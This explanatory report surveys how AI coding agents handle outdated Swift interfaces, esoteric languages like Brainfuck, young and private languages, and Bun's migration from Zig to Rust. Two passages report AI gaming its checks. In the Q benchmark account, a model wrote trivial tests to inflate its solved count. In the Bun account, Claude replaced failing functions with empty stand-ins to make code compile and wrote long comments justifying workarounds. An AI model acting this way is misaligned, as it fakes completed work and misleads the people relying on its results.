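The complaint that comes up most often is that models write Swift in an old style. An interface, in this sense, is the set of functions and types that a library offers to programmers (an API), and Apple revises its interfaces every year. Here is a slider in the style that SwiftUI required when it was new:

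```swift
class Rain: ObservableObject {
    @Published var dropsPerMinute = 60.0
}

struct RainView: View {
    @StateObject private var rain = Rain()
    var body: some View {
        Slider(value: $rain.dropsPerMinute, in: 20...4000)
    }
}
```

And here it is in the style that Apple introduced in 2023:

```swift
@Observable
class Rain {
    var dropsPerMinute = 60.0
}

struct RainView: View {
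    @State private var rain = Rain()
    var body: some View {
        Slider(value: $rain.dropsPerMinute, in: 20...4000)
    }
}
```

Both versions work and would pass a test of the slider, but a difference appears in larger apps. In the old style, a change to any published value makes SwiftUI recompute every view that watches the object, whereas in the new style it recomputes only the views that use that value.

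Old code can also stop compiling when the defaults change. The old style depends on a library called Combine, and newer Xcode projects require a line that imports it. Every model in Gallagher's test used the old style, and all but one left out the import.

Paul Hudson, who teaches Swift, published a list of such habits in late 2025 because, he wrote, four people in four days had asked him for advice on AI-written Swift. The list, summarized in daily.dev's *What to fix in AI generated Swift code*, includes the slider's `ObservableObject` and an old way of pausing a task that requires the duration in nanoseconds, where current Swift accepts `Task.sleep(for: .seconds(2))`. Hudson, quoted in MartianCraft's *How Senior iOS Engineers Are Using AI* (2026), says models have these habits because Swift and its frameworks change quickly, because models have less Swift than Python or JavaScript to learn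 from, and because they struggle with Swift's concurrency rules as much as people do.

Training on public code leads to this error fairly directly, because old code stays on GitHub after the recommended style changes. SwiftUI came out in 2019, so every project from its first four years that needed this feature used the old style. Many later projects did too, because the new style does not run on iOS 16 or earlier. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes the same problem more generally, with training data that mixes code for many versions of a library and models that keep suggesting the old calls. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the age of the training data to be the main cause.

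There are two faults here, and they need different remedies. A model may have been trained on the new style and still use the more common one. A sentence in the project's instruction file should usually fix that, and Hudson turned the list into such a file. Or the interface may be too new to be in the model's training data. Scripting OS X's *Swift re-write for QuickPkg and some thoughts on LLM aided coding* (2026) describes a developer who was rewriting a Python tool in Swift with Claude in March 2026 and had to interrupt the agent because it needed documentation for a new Swift package that it seemed to have no information about.

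Apple (2026) announced in February that agents in Xcode 26.3 could search its documentation and look at pictures of the interface they were building. In Xcode 27, agents search the documentation automatically. *Xcode 27 coding agents* quotes Apple's explanation from June 2026 that an agent's "base knowledge might not include the latest framework information".

There seems to be no published measurement of how often Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models still write outdated Swift. The slider's new style is now more than three years old, so their training data probably includes plenty of it, and Gallagher's result for late 2025 may no longer hold. But any model whose training ended before June 2026 can get information about the interfaces Apple released with iOS 27 only from documentation, and the same will be true of next year's models and interfaces.

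## Brainfuck and other esoteric languages: the same problems, opposite results

A model can learn a new Swift interface from documentation, but it has to learn nearly everything about an esoteric language that way. Hardly any working software uses these languages, so public examples are scarce and AI companies have little reason to train models on them. But each language has a short manual and an interpreter, a program that runs the code directly, so tests are easy to run.

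Two experiments in 2026 tested models on the same 80 problems in Brainfuck and other esoteric languages and got opposite results. In one, models solved between 0 and 11% of the problems in each language. In the other, published in June, the best model solved 99.7%. The models in the June experiment worked as coding agents, and the strongest of them mostly didn't write Brainfuck by hand.

### Eighty problems and a manual

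The problems come from Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench, which has four levels of twenty. Easy problems include adding two integers and reversing a string, medium ones include computing a factorial, and hard ones include checking whether the parentheses in a text balance. The top level has textbook exercises such as the Josephus problem, in which people in a circle drop out one by one until one remains.

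The table lists the five languages and the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name as of May 2026. The last column gives the most problems any model solved with any style of prompt.

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged repositories | Best result out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | strings of eight symbols that change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
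| Befunge-98 | a grid of characters that the computer reads in four directions | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | chains of tiny functions, with no variables | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | a play whose characters hold numbers | 11 | 2 |
| Python, for comparison | ordinary code | 684,596 | 80 |

Python has about 340 times as many tagged repositories as Brainfuck and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

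Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, each with the language's manual but no tools or web access. Every success in the five languages was on an easy problem.

Extra help made little difference. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Even with eight attempts at each problem, every model scored zero in three of the languages. Feedback from the interpreter helped somewhat, and GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 problems to 5 in Brainfuck and from 2 to 9 in Befunge-98. Adding a second model to comment on the failures doubled the calls and gave no further gain.

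Most of the models' Brainfuck programs ran but gave wrong answers, while all of their Whitespace programs and 88–95% of their Unlambda programs were invalid. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to how much public code exists in each language. They argue that a little code is enough for a model to learn a language's syntax but not how to solve problems in it, and that with almost none the model doesn't learn the syntax either.

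I'm not convinced the error types show this. Any text with matching brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, because the interpreter ignores all characters except the eight commands, so a model needs little knowledge to write valid Brainfuck. The repository counts don't fit the explanation well either. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace but the best scores of the five languages, although the Whitespace count may be too high, since a tool for tidying up spaces could carry the same tag.

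The models seem to have failed at Whitespace for a simpler reason. Even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they began with an English sentence or code-block formatting. Standard Whitespace ignores visible characters but treats the spaces between words as instructions, so an introductory sentence is enough to break the program. The models were able to output the necessary characters, since Sharma and Chopra confirmed that they could reproduce a correct Whitespace program when given one.

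The exact figures call for some caution. Every score in both results tables is the same in an earlier version of the paper, but under the names GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one set of names is probably wrong. The two versions also differ on whether the prompt included the six tests. The worked examples came from the 80 problems, although Sharma and Chopra say the examples gave away no solutions. None of this could explain the 89-point gap between Python and the best esoteric result.

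### The same problems with tools

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six coding agents on the problems. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, the GPT-5.4 models in Codex and Kimi K2.5 in OpenCode. The study left out Unlambda because that language's interpreter was too slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in a fixed order, in one long session. It kept its files from one problem to the next, so it could reuse earlier work. It had a one-page summary of the language and could run programs in the interpreter as often as it liked, on inputs it made up. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and learned only how many of the six hidden tests each one passed. The June rules were stricter here than EsoLang-Bench's feedback rounds, which showed the model the expected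 outputs.

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80. The last column gives each model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python bugs from real projects.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
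| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The "xhigh" setting lets the model reason at length. The researchers ran every session three times, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two. Whitespace, in which no model had solved anything, became the easiest of the four languages.

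Access to an interpreter doesn't explain all of this. In the earlier version of the EsoLang-Bench paper, Sharma and Chopra also tested two agents on Brainfuck. Codex solved 11 of the 80 problems and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 10, and all the problems they solved were easy. Most of the easy problems they failed involved reading or printing numbers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the next version of the model, solved 64 in June. The two tests had different rules, so the newer model may account for only part of the gain.

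### A Python program that writes Brainfuck

Numbers are hard in Brainfuck because the language can only read and print single characters. Memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The eleven-character program from the printed EsoLang-Bench run, which was supposed to add two integers, shows how this works:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

On the input "5 7" it does the following:

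1. `,` reads the character "5" and stores its code, 53, in the first cell.
2. `>` moves the pointer to the second cell.
3. `,` reads the next character, which is the space, and stores its code, 32.
4. `[` starts a loop that repeats until the current cell is zero.
5. `<+` moves left and adds one to the first cell, and `>-` moves right and subtracts one from the second.
6. `]` ends the loop. After 32 rounds the first cell holds 85 and the second holds 0.
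7. `<.` moves back to the first cell and prints the character with code 85, which is "U".

The correct output is "12". A correct program has to skip the space, detect minus signs and combine digits into numbers. It also has to handle totals above 255, which don't fit in one cell, and convert the total back into digits. Brainfuck has no functions or names for cells, so someone writing this by hand has to remember what each cell holds and where the pointer is after every symbol. One missing `>` makes all the code after it act on the wrong cells.

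The strongest agents let Python keep track of this. They wrote a Python program whose output was a Brainfuck program, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. A much simplified version looks like this:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.at = 0

    def go(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.at
        self.code += ">" * step + "<" * -step
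        self.at = cell

    def read(self, cell):
        self.go(cell)
        self.code += ","

    def write(self, cell):
        self.go(cell)
        self.code += "."

    def add(self, source, target):
        self.go(source)
        self.code += "["
        self.go(target)
        self.code += "+"
        self.go(source)
        self.code += "-]"

b = BF()
b.read(0)
b.read(1)
b.add(1, 0)
b.write(0)
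print(b.code)
```

This prints the same eleven characters, so it has the same fault. The `go` function tracks the pointer's position and calculates how many arrows to write. To add cell 17 to cell 3, the agent writes `b.add(17, 3)`, and Python produces the fourteen arrows in each direction. The agent can then combine these small functions into larger ones, such as one that reads a whole number.

Sharma and colleagues describe how Opus 4.6 came to generate Brainfuck from Python. It wrote its first three Brainfuck programs, which were 5 to 115 bytes long, by hand. Its hand-written program for adding two integers was 1,884 bytes long and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python library that stored each number as a row of decimal digits, one per cell, with another cell for the sign. The generated Brainfuck program was 24,500 bytes long and passed all six tests. The next problem, multiplication,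 took one submission of 27,631 bytes, because most of the pieces already existed. When a test failed, the successful agents corrected the Python and regenerated the Brainfuck instead of editing it directly.

The failed program in this story may not have been hand-written. Sharma and colleagues also print extracts from a separate session with looser rules, where the first attempt at the same problem already came from a generator, and it failed on negative numbers and large totals. The second attempt again had exactly 24,500 bytes. Two independent sessions would be unlikely to produce programs of the same length, so the two accounts may describe one session.

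GPT-5.4 built a very similar library, with named cells and functions for copying and arithmetic. Nothing in the instructions suggested it. In Whitespace, Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line generator before attempting the first problem. This log contradicts an online summary of the work by Sharma and colleagues, which lists Whitespace among the languages that agents solved without a generator. The agents could write Shakespeare code directly, since it is structured English.

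Brainfuck is also the only one of the four languages without a command that reads a whole number. This may be why Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 on Befunge-98 but solved 12 Brainfuck problems while Opus solved 64.

### What the agents needed

To find out whether the generators caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues took away the agents' shell, which lets an agent run other programs, and told the agents to write the language directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. The drop may overstate the effect of the generators, because the agents probably lost other uses of the shell too, such as running scripts that try a program on many inputs.

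The agents needed a general-purpose language that they knew well, but it mattered less whether that language was Python. Opus 4.6 solved 63 Brainfuck problems with generators written in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust. GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

The researchers then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt contained advice drawn from Opus 4.6's session: treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test edge cases such as zero and negative numbers, and correct the generator instead of the output. Another version added working code, which for Brainfuck was a library for managing cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, and for Befunge-98 was a simulator of the language. Neither version contained a solution to any of the 80 problems.

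| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice did almost nothing, while the code brought Sonnet 4.6 up to Opus 4.6's level on Brainfuck and past it on Befunge-98. So the middle agents could use the method once they had the parts, but had trouble building the parts themselves. The Brainfuck library is a lot of help, though, because it contains the decimal arithmetic that most of the problems depend on, which had stopped earlier agents.

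This suggests a limit to the instruction files that many projects now keep for agents. Telling an agent to use the newer SwiftUI style can work because the agent already knows how to write it. When the agent can't yet do a task, a small library or a test script will probably help more than another page of instructions.

More attempts didn't make up for a missing method either. As the limit on interpreter runs per problem rose from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved on both languages, Sonnet 4.6 improved only on Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom throughout. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much output as Sonnet, so longer output doesn't explain its lead. The harness made little difference here, as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved only one or two fewer problems per language in OpenCode.

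### Whether EsoLang-Bench measured reasoning

The subtitle of the EsoLang-Bench paper calls the test a measure of "genuine reasoning". The argument is that a model that really understood how to add numbers or sort a list could do so in any language, given a manual, so a model that succeeds in Python but fails in Brainfuck must be relying on patterns it has seen many times.

The June results make this hard to maintain. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck results can be arranged by how much the model was allowed to do:

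| Conditions | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Manual only, one attempt | 2 |
| Interpreter feedback, up to five more attempts | 5 |
| Agent, generators forbidden | 29 |
| Agent, generators allowed | 79 |

The same model solved nearly everything at the bottom of the table, so its low score at the top is hard to explain as an inability to reason. The interpreter shows whether a program works, but the model had to design the decimal adder itself. EsoLang-Bench mostly measured whether a model could write a long, fragile program without running it, and its requirement that replies contain only code in the target language ruled out the generator.

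People also need tools for this. One author wrote reference solutions to most of the problems from the same manuals, but used the interpreter to check each attempt. Sharma and Chopra report no human scores, so it is unknown how a programmer would do under the same conditions as the models.

The original claim still has some merit. The models did far worse in these languages than in Python when they had no tools, and experience with Python must account for some of that gap. EsoLang-Bench doesn't show how much of it comes from scarce examples and how much from the languages' deliberate difficulty. Sharma and Chopra argue for scarcity, saying that difficulty alone doesn't bring scores down to single digits because models solve olympiad mathematics and do well in Rust. But olympiad problems come in familiar notation, and Rust is both more common than Brainfuck and much easier to write. They acknowledge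 that a proper test would need an invented language and models that had seen different amounts of it in training.

Gleam and MoonBit come closer to such a test because they are ordinary languages. The models Giagnorio and colleagues tested solved almost nothing in them, so scarcity probably matters a good deal for a model that can't run its code.

### Whether the agents avoided the language

The June agents wrote Python that generated the Brainfuck, so it is partly right to say that they never learned Brainfuck. But the generator has to encode exactly how the language behaves: cells wrap from 255 to 0, a loop tests the current cell, and the pointer must return to the right place before each repetition. An agent that misunderstood any of these rules would generate wrong programs. Programmers do much the same when they use a compiler instead of writing machine instructions by hand.

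The objection matters more for code that other people have to read. A program of 24,500 symbols that adds two integers is correct, but nobody could review or edit it, so a team that adopted it would be maintaining the Python generator instead. The result is also weak evidence of whether an agent could repair a Brainfuck program written by a person, because none of the problems asked for that. The scores of 27 and 29 are a better measure of how well the agents write Brainfuck themselves.

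### Agents that look alike on other benchmarks

The six agents score within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a Python benchmark, but their scores on the esoteric languages span 88 points. A ceiling on SWE-bench Verified doesn't explain the narrow range there, since Claude Opus 5 later scored 96.0% on it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that agents differ in unfamiliar languages in ways that ordinary benchmarks don't show.

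That is probably true, but 88 points exaggerates the difference. Most of the Brainfuck problems need the same routines for reading, storing and printing numbers. An agent that writes these routines can solve dozens of problems, while one that doesn't fails nearly all of them, so a modest difference in ability can produce a huge difference in score. The agents also differ to some extent on other benchmarks, with scores from 41.8% to 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks.

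The two scores reported for Kimi K2.5 may belong to different models. The reported scores are good in Python and the lowest on average in the esoteric languages, which would make Kimi K2.5 the most striking case. But the researchers list the model they called as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier Kimi model.

The June experiment also had favourable conditions. The problems would suit a beginners' course and are precisely described. The interpreters are exact and quick, so an agent could find out at once what a program did. A large project in an obscure language would have fewer of these advantages, and the agent would also have to understand existing code.

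The set isn't much use for measuring the models of late 2026 either, because GPT-5.4 failed only one of its 320 problems. The problems and their tests have also been public since about May 2026, so newer models may have trained on them. Partly for this reason, Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting in November 2026.

All of these languages have public manuals and at least a few public programs, so the models had probably seen some of each language before the test. A company's private language has no public manuals or programs for a model to learn from.

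## New and private languages with no public code

AltScript, the altered JavaScript that a blogger invented to test GPT-4, is a small example of a language with no public code. The post, *Software reasoning in GPT-4*, dates from 31 December 2023, according to the blog's data feed. In AltScript, pipe characters replace the curly braces that mark where a block of code starts and ends. A function that returns the larger of two numbers would look like this:

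```
function larger(a, b) |
    if (a > b) |
        return a;
    |
    return b;
|
```

GPT-4 managed this part, writing a Fibonacci function with pipes in place of braces. The blogger had also hoped it would object that JavaScript already uses the pipe as an operator.

GPT-4 mishandled the rule that list positions are numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on. Its loop for copying a list ended at the number of items, so it copied only half the list. In a list of six, the last item is at position 11, but the loop stopped at position 6.

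AltScript tests whether a model can follow a changed rule when almost all the code it has learned from follows the old one. It can't show whether a model can learn a new language, because GPT-4 already knew nearly all of it. Two prompts from one blogger are weak evidence, but a controlled test from the same year found a similar problem. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 and three other models HumanEval problems in "ThonPy", which is Python except that list positions start at 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 did worse than in ordinary Python, even though real languages such as R also count from 1. So when a new language closely resembles a known one, a model already knows most of the grammar, but it also carries over habits that are wrong in the new language.

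### Two young languages as stand-ins

Private languages are common in some industries. Fares (2026) points out in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* that factory software, such as the code that moves a robot arm, uses specialised languages that rarely appear outside companies, and that researchers have mostly tested models on languages like Python. Outsiders can't easily build a benchmark for these private languages because they don't have access to the code.

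Giagnorio and colleagues instead used two young public languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam reached version 1 in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available that December. Before March 2024, GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones. They tested four models without any help, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their training data probably included very little of either language.

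The benchmarks are translations of three sets of short Python-style exercises: HumanEval, a similar set called MBPP, and McEval-Hard, which the researchers assembled from the hardest problems in a 40-language benchmark. ChatGPT drafted the translations, and two of the researchers corrected them by hand. The tests needed major repairs because ChatGPT was weak in these languages too. Gleam's creator reviewed 50 of the Gleam problems and mostly suggested style changes. The work took about 340 hours, which gives a rough idea of how much time a company would need to test models on its own language.

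The table shows GPT-4o's pass rates. Each is an average over ten separate single attempts.

| Problem set | Problems | Python | Haskell | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 154 | 91.2% | 64.0% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| MBPP | 355 | 84.9% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| McEval-Hard | 227 | 77.7% | 53.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The other three models also solved only 0–1% of McEval-Hard in Gleam and MoonBit. The higher scores on the easier sets don't show much knowledge of the new languages. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the first line of the function, so the model only has to write `return l * l * l;`, which is also valid Java.

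Syntax errors caused most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit, about two thirds for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini. In the other languages, except Java, the share was typically below 10%. Most of the failed Gleam and MoonBit programs therefore couldn't run, whether or not the models had reasoned correctly about the problem.

### What a prompt can teach

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried several ways of teaching the models. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B is the only model that went through all of them. These are its results on McEval-Hard:

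| Remedy | What it requires | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar functions in the prompt | a library of functions with descriptions | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Relevant passages from the documentation | good documentation and a search system | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| A short manual in every prompt | knowing in advance what the tasks need | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.6 million tokens of Gleam, 0.5 million of MoonBit | 3.0% | 10.9% |
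| Further pre-training | 28.3 million tokens of Gleam, 13.7 million of MoonBit | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training plus weight transfer | the same data, and an open model in two versions | 26.1% | 32.6% |

To find relevant documentation, a small model wrote a plan for solving the problem and turned each step into a question, such as how to sort a list. A search then fetched the five closest passages for each question, and the small model summarised them.

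The manual covered exactly the features that the test problems needed, so it was meant to show roughly the most that a prompt could achieve. It worked much better on easy problems, raising the HumanEval score in MoonBit from 11.0% to 32.5%. Even with the manual, Qwen still failed more than 90% of the hard problems.

Prompts helped more in MoonBit than in Gleam. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the models already knew less MoonBit, so new information helped more, and that MoonBit's designers had AI tools in mind. Another reason may be that MoonBit has loops and return statements much like those of Rust or Java. Gleam has neither, so programmers have to write repetition as a function that calls itself. A model can translate a Python solution into MoonBit almost line by line, but often has to restructure it for Gleam.

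This is probably also why documentation helps so much less with a language unlike any the model can already write. A manual for a close relative of Python only has to list the differences. For example, once the model has read that MoonBit's `Array` corresponds to Python's list, it can use everything it has learned about lists. Brainfuck's manual is short and complete, but the model still has to work out even how to add two numbers.

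Two experiments with worked examples fit this account. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on four obscure languages, including Pyth, a very terse language built on Python. The researchers had models write solutions, checked them by hand, and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy, another relative of Python. In the Brainfuck group of languages, three worked examples had added only 0.8 points on average, and Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to the lack of any link between those languages and Python.

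Pyth's syntax is very different from Python's, although the paper describes the two as nearly identical. For example, the Pyth program that adds up a list of numbers is `sQ`. Pyth does share Python's underlying operations, and that may be the resemblance that matters. The Pyth and Brainfuck experiments also differ in the examples they used. The Pyth examples were analogous to the problems being solved and came from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the gain, whereas the Brainfuck examples covered only basic constructs.

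### Training a model on a rare language

Fine-tuning here means training a finished model on pairs of descriptions and functions. Further pre-training can use everything available, including whole files and documentation, so it uses far more of the limited data. On McEval-Hard, further pre-training scored more than twice as high as fine-tuning in MoonBit and four times as high in Gleam.

The difficulty is that further pre-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Companies build an assistant by starting from a base model, which only continues text, and training it to follow instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore trained the base version on the new language and added the missing ability by arithmetic on the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training:

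new model = base model trained on the language + (instruction model − base model)

The part in brackets is roughly what instruction training changed. The subtraction and addition don't need a graphics processor. With this method, a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 22.3% of the hard Gleam problems, while the 32-billion-parameter model solved only 3.9% after fine-tuning. The method needs an open-weight model whose maker has released the versions from before and after instruction training, so a company can't apply it to Claude or GPT.

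It also needs data. The Gleam collection came from 2,159 repositories and the MoonBit collection from 262. A company with a large codebase in its own language may have this much, but one that has just designed a language won't.

*Technical Report* (2025), by Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect, shows the labour involved in building a set of programming problems in Q, a decades-old language that banks use to query large databases of market prices. Q is rare in public code. The team had a model translate programming puzzles from Python into Q and kept the translations that passed tests. In the first run, the model wrote both the solutions and the tests, and the count of solved problems rose quickly because the model had learned to write trivial tests. The team then separated the two jobs, required several tests per problem and reviewed the results by hand, ending with 678 problems.

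Their best model solved 59% of the test problems in one attempt, 29.5 percentage points more than Claude Opus 4, the best commercial model they tried. But puzzles translated from Python produce Q that reads like Python, which isn't how people in finance write it. The team thought the models often gave better general answers about Q before the last two stages of training. A company that trains a model against its own benchmark could easily end up with the same problem.

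### Letting the model run its code

Giagnorio and colleagues had the models write each answer in a single attempt, without compiling or running the code. Most of the failures were errors that a compiler reports immediately. The study therefore measures what a model knows about a new language, but doesn't show how well a coding agent would do in Gleam or MoonBit.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that, using a different young language. Cangjie is a general-purpose language with strict type checking that Huawei released in June 2024. The researchers translated 155 HumanEval problems into it and tested three models from late 2025. The models received either no help, passages from one search of the documentation, passages from up to five searches, or tools to browse the documentation, run code and submit drafts to a few public tests. The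 researchers used hidden tests to judge the final code.

| Model | No help | One search | Up to five searches | Search and run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

Qwen3-Max's score fell from 73.5% to 53.5% when the researchers removed its ability to run code, leaving it hardly better than with five searches alone. The score fell by the same amount when the model could run code but could not use the main documentation search. A compiler can flag a wrong line without showing how to correct it, while documentation can show correct code without identifying the model's mistakes.

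Sonnet 4.5's 45% without help suggests that it had seen some Cangjie or could guess a lot from similar languages. Either way, Cangjie was less unfamiliar to it than a private language would be, so DeepSeek's results are probably a better guide to private languages.

Shen and colleagues also compared the agents with a code generator trained specially on Cangjie, which solved 34.8% of the same problems. The generator was built on a 6.7-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the models in the table, so its score is weak evidence against further training. The comparison does suggest that a company with access to a strong model should try giving it a compiler and documentation before paying for training.

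### A company's own language

AgentScript is Salesforce's own language for building customer-service chatbots. The company publishes a guide to it, but almost no AgentScript code is public. *AgentScript-Eval* (November 2026), from a project at Salesforce, tested models on 100 tasks drawn from real development work: 30 ask for a chatbot built from a written specification, 40 for repairs to a broken one, and 30 for an improvement to a working one. A program passes only if it compiles and the chatbot behaves correctly in each of several scripted conversations.

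Claude Opus 4.8, which solves 84.4% of SWE-bench Multilingual, did much worse here:

| Setup | Tasks solved | Programs that compiled | Solved when writing from scratch | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no documentation | 25% | 38% | 0% | 9,900 |
| Agent that can compile and test | 33% | 64% | 16.7% | 835,000 |
| Agent with written guidance | 28% | 89% | 6.7% | 480,000 |
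| Agent with guidance as a plugin | 14% | 86% | 13.3% | 389,000 |
| Same plugin, main guide rewritten | 37% | 98% | 10.0% | 440,000 |

None of the other four models did better than Opus 4.8 in a single attempt, and none solved a from-scratch task that way.

With the rewritten guide, Opus 4.8 had almost no trouble with the grammar, yet it still failed 63 of the 100 tasks. Many AgentScript mistakes compile. For example, a programmer might turn on `require_user_confirmation` as a precaution for a simple lookup, which makes the chatbot stop to ask the customer for permission. Code that swaps two outputs of an action can also compile. The agents could run their drafts against the task's own tests, so they often knew that something was wrong but couldn't fix it.

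The rewrite shortened the guide's main file from 830 lines to 461 and moved the details into separate files that the agent could open when needed. The total number of words hardly changed, but the number of solved tasks rose from 14 to 37. The smaller differences don't support firm conclusions. The agent solved four more tasks with the best guidance than with none, and when writing from scratch it solved five of 30 tasks without guidance and three with it. Claude Sonnet 5, the only other model tested as an agent, did slightly better with the original written guidance than with the rewritten plugin.

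These scores are far below the Cangjie ones, and the unfamiliar language is probably only part of the reason. The Cangjie problems are short functions with exact answers, whereas an AgentScript task requires building a whole chatbot in at most 15 minutes, on a platform that can respond differently each time. To separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the tasks, someone would have to set the same tasks on a chatbot platform that uses Python, or measure how many an experienced Salesforce developer solves in the same time.

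An agent might also get around a difficult language by writing Python that generates the code, as the strongest agents did with Brainfuck in tests by Sharma and colleagues. This would help with the grammar, but the agent would still need to know how the platform behaves to generate correct code.

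## Moving whole programs to another language or toolchain

Migrating a working program means rewriting it in another language, or moving it to other tools, without changing its behaviour. In one respect this is easier than writing AgentScript from a guide, because the old program describes exactly what the new one must do, and anyone unsure about a detail can run it to check.

Results from 2026 vary widely, though. In May, coding agents moved Bun, a program of more than half a million lines, from one language to another in 11 days. In August, researchers published the results of 520 migration attempts, most of them on much smaller programs, and only 28 met their standard.

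### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and also installs packages and bundles and tests code, has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in Zig, a small language that leaves memory management to the programmer. The team kept fixing the same kinds of bugs, such as using memory after freeing it or never freeing it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a port by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for other work.

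Most of what is known about the port comes from people with a stake in it. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The port used Claude Code with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic sells both.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner decided to port all of it at once and to keep the structure of the old code, so that the Rust would read like translated Zig and the team could tidy it up later. The work went roughly like this:

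1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Claude then worked out how long each piece of memory had to last, which Rust needs to know and Zig code leaves unstated.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers received only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and an instruction to assume it was wrong.
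4. None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided up the list.
5. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until none were left.

The last step depended on Bun's tests, which happen to be written in TypeScript and check the program from outside, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. According to Sumner, every test passed on all platforms before the merge on 14 May, and the team skipped or deleted none. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

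Sumner wrote little of the code but read the agents' output throughout and changed their instructions when they repeated a mistake. Two minutes into the main translation, the agents began undoing each other's work through Git, which tracks changes to the code, so Sumner banned most Git commands. When told to get everything to compile, Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours.

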